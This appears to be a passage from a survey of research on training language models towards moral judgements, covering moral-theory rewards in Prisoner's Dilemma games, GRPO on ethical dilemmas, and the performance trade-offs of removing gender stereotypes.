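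Senthilkumar and colleagues put more weight on the Dirichlet loss, which fell by about 29% for Zephyr and Mistral on the dilemmas. Much of that improvement may come from the models becoming less confident. In one dilemma, 80% of people thought that being angry with a boyfriend over trust was worse than posting amateur work on a piano forum. Mistral gave the piano post a 95% probability of being worse, which gives a cross-entropy of 2.37. Lowering that probability to 50% would cut the cross-entropy to 0.69, even if Mistral hadn't learned which action most people thought was worse.

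The abstract also reports that Mistral matched GPT-4o after fine-tuning. The text gives Mistral's score on the dilemmas as 0.6699, almost equal to GPT-4o's 0.6691, but the results table gives 0.6999. The percentage improvement in the table fits 0.6999, so the claim is probably based on a typing error.

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tried to teach models how people judge fair shares. In their scenarios, four pirates divide ten items. In one, the model plays a pirate who values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket, together worth $73. That is more than a quarter of the total ($59), but the pirate may still prefer another's share. Some questions ask whether the share is acceptable, and others ask whether the pirate would keep it or swap.

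They used LoRA to fine-tune Phi-4 (14 billion weights) and Gemma-3 (27 billion) on 1,190 human answers. The table shows what percentage of each model's answers matched individual people's answers on new scenarios, before and after fine-tuning. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common human answer to each question.

| Question | Information shown | Phi-4 | Gemma-3 | Most common answer |
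|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable? | Own share | 55.7 → 78.7 | 32.8 → 70.5 | 88.5 |
| Acceptable? | All shares | 27.4 → 79.5 | 79.5 → 79.5 | 84.9 |
| Acceptable? | All shares and others' valuations | 5.7 → 64.2 | 37.7 → 64.2 | 79.2 |
| Keep or swap? | All shares | 80.6 → 88.1 | 70.1 → 16.4 | 88.1 |
| Keep or swap? | All shares and others' valuations | 60.7 → 53.6 | 58.2 → 17.9 | 66.1 |
| All questions | | 46.0 → 72.8 | 55.7 → 49.7 | 81.4 |

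Phi-4's overall gain of 27 points is misleading because, when shown all the shares, the model rated its own share acceptable every time, whether or not people did. Gemma-3 ended with exactly the same scores on those two sets of questions, so it probably did the same. Gemma-3 lost 54 and 40 points on the swap questions, which are part of the task it was trained on, so fine-tuning can damage moral performance as well as unrelated abilities.

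The way Han and colleagues ran the models explains some of the uniformity. They set Phi-4 and Gemma-3 to give their most probable answer, so a model that had learned that 80% of people accept a share would still answer "yes" every time. Reading the probabilities, as Senthilkumar and colleagues did, would show whether a model had learned the split. But this setting doesn't explain why Phi-4 also answered "yes" in scenarios where most people said "no". When others' valuations were shown, answering "yes" every time scored 15 points lower than giving the most common answer to each question would have.

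Han and colleagues conclude that current collections of human fairness judgements are too small. That is plausible, since the training data covered only 298 scenarios, but they report no runs with more or less data that would test it.

### What pretraining already holds

Fine-tuning on moral data works far better when a model has already learned from ordinary text. Forbes and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-2 XL on the 292,000 rules of thumb in Social Chemistry, one starting from random weights and the other from pretrained weights. Raters scored the relevance of the rules each copy generated on a scale from 1 to 3. The copy that started from random weights scored 1.37, barely above the 1.25 for randomly chosen rules, and the pretrained copy scored 2.53.

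Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for this earlier learning inside seven pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. For each moral foundation, they averaged a model's internal activations on scenarios about that foundation and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, which gave a direction in the space of activations. They then measured how far the activations for human-labeled Reddit posts lay along each direction.

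All five directions separated the relevant posts from others in all seven pretrained models, though sometimes weakly. The researchers report only that a post with the relevant label scored higher than one without it more than 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This still counts against a strong form of the pragmatics argument, because models trained only to predict text had picked up some of the moral categories that people use.

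Later training rearranged these directions but didn't create them. Instruction tuning strengthened the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity in Mistral-7B, but weakened it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. This was general post-training, so the experiment doesn't show what fine-tuning on Social Chemistry or Scruples would do.

A direction for care can help detect that a post is about suffering, but it doesn't show whether someone acted wrongly or how many people would say so. Fine-tuning can teach a model to make those judgments and express them in a particular form, though the Scruples and treasure results suggest that learning how opinion divides is harder.

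A model's answers to moral questions can also change without fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues took a direction representing a moral foundation and added it to a model's activations while the model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added, and small amounts preserved general ability. The weights stay the same, so the model returns to its original behaviour when the direction is no longer added. The experiment didn't test whether the model would also act differently.

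## Training models to follow a named moral theory

The datasets described so far record what people judged or wrote. Researchers can also turn a moral theory into a training signal by writing it as a formula that scores actions or a rule that picks one. Nobody has to label each case by hand, and critics can read the formula or rule and dispute it. Researchers have tried this with duties, with total welfare, and with Kant's question about what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The trained models usually moved towards the chosen theory. Only one of the four main studies tested an unrelated ability afterwards, and it found almost no change.

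### Duty and welfare in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained language models to play the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For example, both might earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting always earns a player more within a single round, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Because the game repeats, players can respond to each other's earlier choices.

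Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward the model with its own points. Tennant and colleagues used moral rewards instead, which Tennant, in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier studied in simpler agents that didn't use language. The duty-based reward penalises one act, which is betraying a player who has just cooperated:

duty reward = −ξ if the model defects after the other player cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0

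The utilitarian reward counts both players equally:

utilitarian reward = model's points + other player's points

The table works out both rewards for a round that follows cooperation by the other player, with ξ set to 3.

| Model's move | Other player's move | Model's points | Duty reward | Utilitarian reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 | 4 |
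| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | −3 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | −3 | 2 |

If the other player cooperated in the previous round, both moral rewards favour cooperation, whatever that player does next. If the other player defected, the duty reward is 0 for either move, so the model can retaliate without penalty. The utilitarian reward still favours cooperation, even with someone who defects every time, because cooperating with a defector gives the two players 4 points in total (0 + 4), while defecting gives them 2 (1 + 1).

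The models learned strategies that fitted their rewards, both against opponents with fixed strategies and against opponents that were also learning. Some of these strategies carried over to other games of the same form. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, object that this does not show the models had learned a general principle, because the new games were too similar to the training game and the training was too long. Tennant and colleagues did not test arithmetic, factual knowledge or other general abilities, so the effect of this training on them is unknown.

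### A selfish agent and a Kantian one

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised fine-tuning instead. They made two versions of GPT-4o, one selfish and one moral. The moral version follows *homo moralis*, a model of behaviour that the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed in 2013. The two versions maximise different quantities:

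selfish utility = expected points against the predicted opponent

moral utility = (1 − κ) × selfish utility + κ × expected points if the opponent used the same strategy

The second term of the moral utility is the Kantian part, and Lu and colleagues gave it half the weight (κ = 0.5).

The training examples came from a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move. In one example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player gets 34. The calculation assumes that 28% of opponents cooperate after the first player cooperates, and 11% cooperate after the first player defects. Cooperating first then earns an average of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points, and defecting first earns 43.7, so a selfish player cooperates when moving first. When moving second, a selfish player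 always defects, because defecting earns more whatever the first player did.

With the same payoffs, the moral calculation instead makes repaying cooperation the better strategy. Given an equal chance of moving first or second, the selfish strategy earns an average of 51.2 points against the predicted opponent. If both players used it, the first would always cooperate and the second would always betray, for an average of 62. Repaying cooperation earns slightly less against the predicted opponent, 49.7, but 81 if both players do it. Averaging the two scores for each strategy gives 56.6 for the selfish strategy and 65.3 for repaying cooperation.

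Each version of GPT-4o was trained on 400 examples with the calculation written out. The table compares their play in six new variants of the game with that of 112 people. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the average predicted share of opponents who would repay cooperation.

| Player | Cooperates first | Repays cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Predicts others will repay |
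|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 31 | 6 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 98 | 2 | 67 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to be selfish | 66 | 100 | 34 | 66 |
| Selfish version | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Moral version | 98 | 89 | 6 | 80 |

GPT-4o still repaid cooperation every time when instructed in a short prompt to care only about its own points, but it stopped completely after fine-tuning.

The moral version's averages are close to those of the original GPT-4o, but it seems to have learned more than a habit of cooperating. In one of the six games, each player gets 45 if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 90 and the other player 10. If every second mover betrayed a cooperative first mover, a player equally likely to have either role would average 50, more than 45, so the Kantian test favours betrayal. In this game, GPT-4o returned cooperation 90% of the time and the moral version 32%.

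The training transferred less well to a bargaining game in which one player proposes an equal or unequal split and the other can reject an unequal one. According to Lu and colleagues, a Kantian player would propose the unequal split and accept any offer. The moral version always proposed the equal split and rejected about half of the unequal offers. The selfish version did no better, since it rejected every offer of 15 points even though rejecting left it with 10.

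On questions about self-driving cars, the two versions' answers differed more as intended. Each version rated, out of 100, its willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. The selfish version gave a rating of 87.5 when the other passenger was a coworker and 20 when it was a family member. The moral version gave ratings of 67 and 66.

Lu and colleagues also tested general performance. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the fine-tuned model got 37% of its attempted answers right, compared with 36% for GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step. It did well on tests of social bias and refusal, and its score for resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards rose from 0.22 to 0.84. Nothing in the training examples obviously explains such a large rise. The scores are for one "fine-tuned model", which could be either version. The tests did not cover mathematics,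 programming or long writing.

The moral training may have made the model worse at predicting other players' behavior in the games, a loss that SimpleQA couldn't detect. The moral version predicted that 80% of opponents would repay cooperation, but only 31% of people did, and its training examples had assumed 28%. The original GPT-4o also overestimated cooperation, but by less. The Kantian calculation assumes that the opponent plays the same strategy, and training on it may have led the model to predict that opponents would. This resembles Shapira and colleagues' finding that alignment shifts a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave.

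### Rewarding reasoning about dilemmas

An and Du wanted a model to apply a theory to situations described in words. They selected 680 dilemmas from an existing dataset, each with two possible actions and each one on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, and chose an action each time. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy can't fight now but soon will. Claude chose to kill him when reasoning as a utilitarian, but not when reasoning as a deontologist or a virtue ethicist.

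The theories disagreed in 171 of the dilemmas. An and Du used 119 of these for reinforcement learning and 50 for testing. They first taught Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion weights, to write out its reasoning before its decision, then trained a separate copy for each theory.

An answer earned 3 points for choosing the theory's action, −1 for choosing the other action and −3 if the choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to 2 points. This limit keeps keywords from outweighing the choice, since an answer that chooses the wrong action can score at most 1, less than the 3 points for a right choice with no keywords.

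The training method was group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the developers of the mathematics model DeepSeekMath introduced in 2024. It begins by having the model write several answers to the same prompt, four in this case. The reward formula scores each answer, and GRPO compares each score with the rest of its group:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

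Suppose the four answers score 3.6, 3.0, 0.2 and −3.0. Their mean is 0.95 and their standard deviation is 2.62, so their advantages are 1.01, 0.78, −0.29 and −1.51. Training raises the probability of the first two answers and lowers that of the others, in proportion to these numbers. Older methods train a second network to estimate what score to expect for each prompt. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need that network.

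GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. It divides an answer's new probability by its probability when the model wrote it. With a limit of 20%, making an answer with a positive advantage more likely stops improving the training objective once this ratio passes 1.2. The standard formula also includes a KL penalty.

The table shows An and Du's scores on the 50 unseen dilemmas. Each row adds up to about 1.

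| Model | Utilitarian score | Duty score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian choices | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on duty-based choices | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The utilitarian score rose by 0.757 and the duty score by 0.450. Training on virtue ethics lowered the virtue score, which was highest before training. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics and had little left to learn. That would explain why the score didn't rise, but not why it fell. The fall may have happened because GRPO learns only from differences between answers in the same group. If all four answers chose the virtuous action, they would differ only in their keyword counts, and training would reward only word choice.

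These scores exaggerate the change in the model's decisions. An and Du first measured how far the model's choices agreed with each theory, then converted the three results into shares:

score for a theory = exp(its agreement / τ) / sum of exp(agreement / τ) over all three theories

With τ = 0.1, a model that agreed with virtue ethics 60% of the time and with each of the others 50% of the time would score 0.58 for virtue, so a rise of 0.757 doesn't mean the model changed its answer in 76% of the dilemmas. The duty score is also the highest the run reached on the test dilemmas themselves. It came halfway through the 150 training steps, and the score then declined.

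The model may also have learned to prefer whichever action came second. In the evaluation data, the second action was labelled the utilitarian choice in 41.3% of dilemmas and the duty choice in 25.1%. The theories disagree in only about a quarter of dilemmas, so the gap must be much wider among those. Unless An and Du shuffled the options, a preference for the second action would make the model look utilitarian. Reversing the order in the test would show whether it had this preference. An and Du report no test of general ability.

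### Whether moral training needs diverse answers

Many moral questions have several defensible answers, but reinforcement learning tends to train a model to give only the kind that receives the highest reward. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether moral reasoning needs a method that preserves a wider range of answers. They compared four reward-maximising methods, including GRPO, with FlowRL, which trains a model to produce each answer with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward). With β = 10, two answers with rewards of 0.8 and 0.7 would appear in a ratio of about 73 to 27, while a purely reward-maximising model would always produce the first.

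The rewards came from MoReBench, a benchmark with detailed, human-written criteria for good reasoning about each dilemma. An answer gains points for meeting desirable criteria and loses points for meeting undesirable ones. The Public part contains practical dilemmas, and the Theory part tests reasoning within a particular philosophy. Using GPT-5 as the judge during training would have been too expensive, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate it. The small model's judgements matched GPT-5's 87% of the time on the Public part and 69% on the Theory part.

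The table gives scores for single answers, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, Public | Llama-3.1-8B, Public | Qwen2.5-7B, Theory | Llama-3.1-8B, Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

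DAPO, a reward-maximising method, did best in every column, so high scores don't require a method that seeks diversity. But FlowRL, which does seek diversity, beat GRPO and PPO in all four columns and came second in three. It was the only diversity-seeking method compared, so the results don't show that seeking diversity is a disadvantage.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to how high-scoring answers are distributed. For each of several questions, they mapped 500 such answers by meaning. Answers to mathematics problems formed several clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas mostly formed one. In one dilemma, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. Six answers from models trained with three methods all recommended writing an honest, constructive review and speaking privately with the brand.

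This agreement may come from the marking scheme as much as from morality, because criteria that reward listing the people affected and weighing both sides will favour answers with that pattern. Zhang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on how they defined the reward. They used mathematics problems only to compare the spread of good answers, and did not test whether moral training changed the models' mathematical or other general abilities.

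### Conflicting theories and exploitation

A model that follows one theory faithfully can give a bad answer where another theory has the better argument. For example, MoralReason's utilitarian training rewards killing a wounded enemy, which the laws of war forbid. A utilitarian could also reject that answer, since a general practice of killing the wounded would probably cause more suffering. The model learns Claude Sonnet 4's application of the theory, including any mistakes.

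An and Du's experiment scores only agreement with the chosen theory, so it can't show whether the trained models' answers became better or worse overall. But it does show that training on one theory can shift a model's choices away from the others where the theories conflict. That is a drawback for an assistant that advises people with different moral views, even if its arithmetic is unaffected. The Theory part of MoReBench suggests an alternative, training a model to reason within whichever theory the user names.

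Moral training can also leave a model open to exploitation, depending on the theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the utilitarian reward favours cooperating with a player who always defects, while the duty reward allows retaliation. Lu and colleagues' moral version was also hard to exploit when it moved second, cooperating after only 6% of defections.

The moral version was easier to exploit when it moved first. In one game, each player got 55 points if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 90 and the other player got 10. Only 20% of people cooperated after the first player cooperated, and 6% cooperated after a defection. Against them, cooperating first would earn 0.20 × 55 + 0.80 × 10 = 19 points on average, and defecting first would earn 24.2. The moral version cooperated first every time, but so did the selfish version. Lu and colleagues attribute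 the selfish version's choice to a training set with too many games where cooperating first earns more. The moral theory alone therefore doesn't explain the mistake.

Leaving a model without moral training has its own risks. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested existing models in repeated games where the moral choice means giving up points, and found that the models often failed to act morally even when the prompt made the moral context explicit.

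Lu and colleagues tested exploitation over a longer period with a pricing experiment in which two sellers set prices for 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, the moral version charged an average of 1.68 against a selfish rival, which charged 1.66. At those prices, the moral seller would earn a profit of about 28.5 per round and the selfish one 30.5, according to the experiment's demand formula. Lu and colleagues attribute the rival's advantage to the moral version's reluctance to change its price.

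The moral seller earned only slightly less against a selfish rival than it would have against another moral seller, since two moral sellers at their average price of 1.64 would earn about 28.6 each. These figures come from only a few runs. The original GPT-4o, which cooperated readily in the Prisoner's Dilemma, charged 1.84 when paired with itself, the closest of any pair to the monopoly price. When sellers cooperate, their customers pay more, and a utilitarian reward that counts only the two sellers' profits would encourage this.

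## Removing gender stereotypes: forgetting as the source of the loss

Most of the studies so far either didn't test unrelated abilities or found small changes without establishing the cause. In *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in one kind of moral training, the removal of gender stereotypes. They chose it partly because changing a pronoun can reverse a stereotype without altering the rest of the text. They concluded that the performance loss comes from forgetting language in general, and that training on unaltered text causes just as much forgetting.

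### Swapping the pronouns

A pretrained model usually gives "he" a higher probability than "she" when a sentence is about a doctor. Counterfactual data augmentation works against this by swapping the gendered words in ordinary text and training the model on the result. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, give this example:

- Original: the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe
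- Swapped: the doctor went to the room and she grabbed the syringe

Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 at that point and "she" 0.2. Training on the swapped sentence pushes the score of "she" up by 0.8 and that of "he" down by 0.6, by the same calculation that trained the model to write "rude" instead of "fine". *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), an early account of the method, bases it on the principle that an unbiased model should treat both sentences in such a pair alike.

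A program makes the swaps from a list of word pairs, so nobody has to write or label examples. But the program ignores context, so it turns "She gets pregnant" into "He gets pregnant", as Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) point out in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*. Some researchers train on the original and swapped sentences together, but Liu and colleagues trained only on the swapped ones.

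### Why the target is 50

Liu and colleagues measured stereotypes with StereoSet (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), a test of 16,995 items about gender, professions, race and religion. Crowd workers in the United States wrote the items. One item is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish" (unrelated).

The stereotype score is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than its opposite. The target is 50 because a model with no overall leaning would favour each about equally often. Meade and colleagues measured a score of 60.3 for BERT-base on the gender items. Liu and colleagues report 71.8 for the pretrained version of Llama-3.2-1B and 69.2 for the instruction-tuned version, so general post-training had removed little of the stereotyping.

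A model that chose at random would also score 50, though it would be useless. StereoSet therefore includes a language modelling score, the percentage of comparisons in which the model ranks a meaningful option above the unrelated one. Nadeem and colleagues combine the two scores:

combined score = language modelling score × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

Here s is the stereotype score. A perfect model gets 100 × 50 / 50 = 100, and a random one gets 50 × 50 / 50 = 50.

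### Three sets of news articles

Researchers who try to remove stereotypes want selective forgetting, where the model loses only the stereotype. They want to avoid overall forgetting, which is a general decline in how well the model predicts text. Liu and colleagues measured overall forgetting as the rise in average loss per word on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A higher loss means higher perplexity.

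Liu and colleagues trained BERT-base and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on each of three sets of about 10,000 samples of news text. In the first set, they swapped the gendered words. The second kept the same text unswapped, with its stereotypes intact, and the third had no gendered words. The downstream task was SST, in which a model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The table summarises the results for BERT, on which they base most of their analysis.

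| Training text | Stereotype score | Overall forgetting | Sentiment classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | Settles at 50 | Moderate | Best, with unswapped |
| Unswapped | Falls somewhat | About the same as swapped | About the same as swapped |
| No gendered words | Reaches 50, then tends to pass it | Much greater | Much worse |

The comparison between swapped and unswapped text is the most informative, because the two sets differ only in their gendered words. Training on either set caused about the same amount of forgetting and left BERT about equally good at classifying sentiment. Teaching the model to abandon the stereotype therefore added little to the performance lost through further training.

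Even training on text without gendered words brought BERT's stereotype score to 50. Further training on that text tended to push BERT towards the opposite stereotypes, while training on the swapped text kept the score steady. Swapping does have an effect of its own, but a score of 50 at a single point in training could come from forgetting alone.

It is less clear why text without gendered words caused the most forgetting. One possibility is the effect on rare words reported in *A Deafening Silence*. "He" and "she" never appear in this text, so training only pushes their scores down, and the model then predicts Wikipedia biographies badly. That would raise the measured forgetting even if the model lost little ability. It can't be the whole explanation, because sentiment classification also became much worse.

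### Two remedies that failed

A KL penalty should limit forgetting by keeping the model's predictions close to those it made before fine-tuning. Its usual form is

total loss = loss on the training text + λ × KL

KL = Σ P_new(w) × log [P_new(w) / P_old(w)]

The sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the sentence about the doctor, suppose training changes the probabilities of "he" and "she" from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.4 each and doesn't change the probabilities of the other words. Then KL is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.6) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.115. With λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.012 to the loss, and with λ = 0.001 it adds 0.0001.

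The example also shows a weakness of the penalty, which applies to the intended change from "he" to "she" as well as to any accidental change. Liu and colleagues tried values of λ between 0.001 and 0.1. At 0.1, BERT no longer reached a stereotype score of 50. Overall forgetting was no lower than without the penalty, and sentiment classification was slightly worse.

This is surprising because *RL's Razor* found that drift on the new task was the best predictor of forgetting. The explanation may be that Liu and colleagues computed the penalty on the training sentences, as is usual. That would have restrained BERT's predictions on the swapped news articles but left its predictions on Wikipedia free to change.

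For the other remedy, Liu and colleagues added varying amounts of news text without gendered words to the 10,000 swapped samples. Every mixture brought BERT's stereotype score to 50, but overall forgetting grew with each addition, and the model trained on the largest mixture did worst at sentiment classification.

The added text came from the same news source, so it drew the model further towards news. Text from Wikipedia might have had the opposite effect, since both BERT and WikiText rely heavily on it. Meade and colleagues trained BERT on swapped sentences from Wikipedia, and a version of perplexity adapted to BERT improved from 4.47 to 4.10. They suspect the extra training on Wikipedia was responsible. Some of the forgetting in Liu and colleagues' experiment may therefore be a shift from one style of writing to another. Their results show that adding more news doesn't help, but adding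 text like the model's original training data still might.

### Pronouns and neutral phrases

Liu and colleagues attribute the forgetting to unwanted associations. Suppose a news item about a cardiologist contains the phrase "give us a call this afternoon", and the program has changed the cardiologist's pronoun to "she". The change is meant to teach the model that cardiologists can be women. But the model is trained to predict the whole sentence, so it may also learn to associate "she" with asking for a phone call.

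The original sentence would create a similar link with "he", which could explain why swapped and unswapped text caused equal forgetting. Liu and colleagues draw on dynamic semantics, a linguistic theory that a sentence conveys several layers of information, and a stereotype is only one of them. They see the problem as another case of the pragmatics argument, because the training ignores the context around the pronoun.

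This explanation doesn't fit the paper's own results well. Text without gendered words can't teach a model to link a pronoun to a neutral phrase, yet training BERT on such text caused the most forgetting. Unwanted links may contribute to the loss, but something else must account for most of it in that case, and ordinary overwriting of weights would be enough to explain it.

An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (Liu, Afshari and colleagues, 2024), gives a simpler explanation. It attributes the damage to the training text, which is usually of lower quality than the pretraining text, and suggests that good text with longer passages would reduce the damage. This explanation fits the BERT results better because it doesn't depend on pronouns.

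### Support from a larger experiment

In *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison on RoBERTa-base with far more text. They took Wikipedia sentences that mention professions and added a gender-swapped copy of each, for a total of 6.1 gigabytes of training text. They trained one copy of the model on this text and another on the original sentences alone.

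They also tried a method that freezes all the original weights and trains only a new embedding for each of 303 professions. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model. The new embeddings contain about 232,000 numbers in total, or 0.21% of the model's size.

The table shows results on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes SST. The columns give scores for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and classifying sentiment, along with the average across all eight tasks used.

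| Further training | Grammar | Inference | Sentiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 78.4 | 95.4 | 86.5 |
| Unswapped text, all weights | 40.2 | 66.4 | 95.0 | 81.4 |
| Original and swapped text, all weights | 38.9 | 60.2 | 94.7 | 80.2 |
| Unswapped text, new embeddings only | 59.6 | 73.1 | 95.4 | 85.1 |
| Original and swapped text, new embeddings only | 50.5 | 68.7 | 95.4 | 83.3 |

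Training all the weights on unswapped text lowered scores by 5.1 points on average, and adding the swaps increased the drop to 6.3 points. Further training on a narrow set of sentences therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the drop. This supports Liu and colleagues' main finding on a different model, with different text and a wider set of tasks.

The swaps also hurt performance, though. When Fatemi and colleagues trained only the new embeddings, performance fell by 1.4 points with unswapped text and 3.2 with swapped text, so the swaps accounted for more than half of the loss. They found that the swapping program sometimes changed a pronoun but missed a rare noun such as "spinster", which left mismatched sentences. They think these errors contributed to the lower score on the grammar task.

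Freezing the weights also reduced bias more than full training did. On a test where the model decides whether a pronoun refers to a profession or to another person, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 57.3% with full training and to 64.5% with frozen weights and new embeddings. The method reached nearly its full gain after 20,000 training steps, when the GLUE average was still 85.9, down 0.6 points. Part of the trade-off therefore comes from training longer than necessary.

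### How far the finding extends

Liu and colleagues set a maximum of 400 passes through the data in batches of 16. For 10,000 samples, that is

10,000 × 400 ÷ 16 = 250,000 updates

PALMS needed only 40, at a learning rate 25 times lower. The longer experiment makes forgetting easy to see, but it doesn't show how much general performance a model would lose if training stopped once the stereotype score reached 50. Both models are also small, with about 110 million and one billion weights.

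Sentiment classification is a poor choice as the only downstream task because it is one of the hardest to damage. In Fatemi and colleagues' results, full training on the swapped text lowered the sentiment score by 0.7 points and the grammar score by 25.2. When Kaneko and colleagues added swapped sentences to BERT's training data for each of nine GLUE tasks, sentiment had the smallest loss, at 0.11 points, or about one answer in 872.

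Average scores can also hide losses on text about the subject of the training. Only 187 of the 872 sentiment items contained a female word, and the loss on those was 0.81 points. On the grammar task, the loss was 1.36 points overall and 3.42 on items with female words. Liu and colleagues' experiment may therefore understate the damage to other tasks and to text about women.

The link between forgetting and task performance is also a correlation. Longer training and more text both increased forgetting and worsened sentiment classification, so a third factor, such as how far the weights had moved, could have caused both. Meade and colleagues found that higher perplexity did not always come with a similar drop in task performance. Training GPT-2 on swapped text raised its perplexity from 30.2 to 35.3 but also raised its GLUE average from 73.0 to 74.2. Another method, which subtracts the component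 of a sentence's internal representation that encodes gender, more than doubled perplexity to 65.5 but lowered the GLUE average by only 0.4.

Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on each GLUE task lets a model relearn what the task requires. If so, a moderate rise in perplexity may do little harm to a model that will be trained further, though the much longer training in Liu and colleagues' experiment could cause damage that is harder to repair. An assistant that people use without further training can't recover this way, so GLUE scores may understate how much performance it has lost.

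### Earlier work with a better trade-off

Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, had used swapped text with almost no loss of accuracy. They pretrained BERT-large from scratch on Wikipedia, with both the original and the swapped version of every sentence that contained a gendered word.

In one test, they had the model rate how similar sentences like "A nurse is walking" are to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking". They then compared the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession. The correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.06, while performance on ordinary sentence pairs stayed at 0.89. Performance at identifying what pronouns refer to fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, and accuracy at identifying people's professions from their biographies stayed at 0.87.

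This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, because a model that learns from balanced text from the start has no earlier training to forget. When Webster and colleagues instead continued training an existing model on swapped sentences alone, as Liu and colleagues did, the stereotypes changed more but sometimes reversed. Pretraining from scratch avoids the problem but means repeating the most expensive part of a model's development. It also removed the stereotypes only in part. The swaps covered words such as "man" and "woman" but not first names, and BERT's associations with names hardly changed.

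Later studies of larger models also report small losses. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of RLHF designed for safety barely changed the accuracy of two seven-billion-weight chat models on tests of reading, reasoning and truthfulness. Task vectors, which edit the weights directly, removed more bias than these methods but reduced general ability. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that stereotype scores fell by a large amount while language modelling scores stayed stable. It also notes that counterfactual data augmentation tends to work on some kinds of bias but generalise poorly to others.

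Larger models seem less vulnerable to this loss. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) compares four methods across ten models and finds that the larger ones better withstood damage to their language modelling, which was occasionally catastrophic. Trying to reduce one kind of bias also often affected others, such as those about race or religion. None of the four methods was long fine-tuning on swapped text, so these results don't show how Liu and colleagues' procedure would affect a large model. But they give reason to doubt that every attempt to remove stereotypes harms general performance as much as that procedure did.

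### Combining the old model with the new

Because they see forgetting as unavoidable during this kind of training, Liu and colleagues suggest using the original model alongside the debiased one. The idea comes from Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, who average the two models' predictions for every word:

P(w) = α × P_debiased(w) + (1 − α) × P_original(w)

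The predictions come entirely from the original model when α = 0 and entirely from the debiased one when α = 1. Liang and colleagues also let α vary from word to word. They set it by scoring how strongly each candidate word is associated with a social group, then averaging the scores of the likely candidates that appear on a list of sensitive words, weighted by the original model's probabilities.

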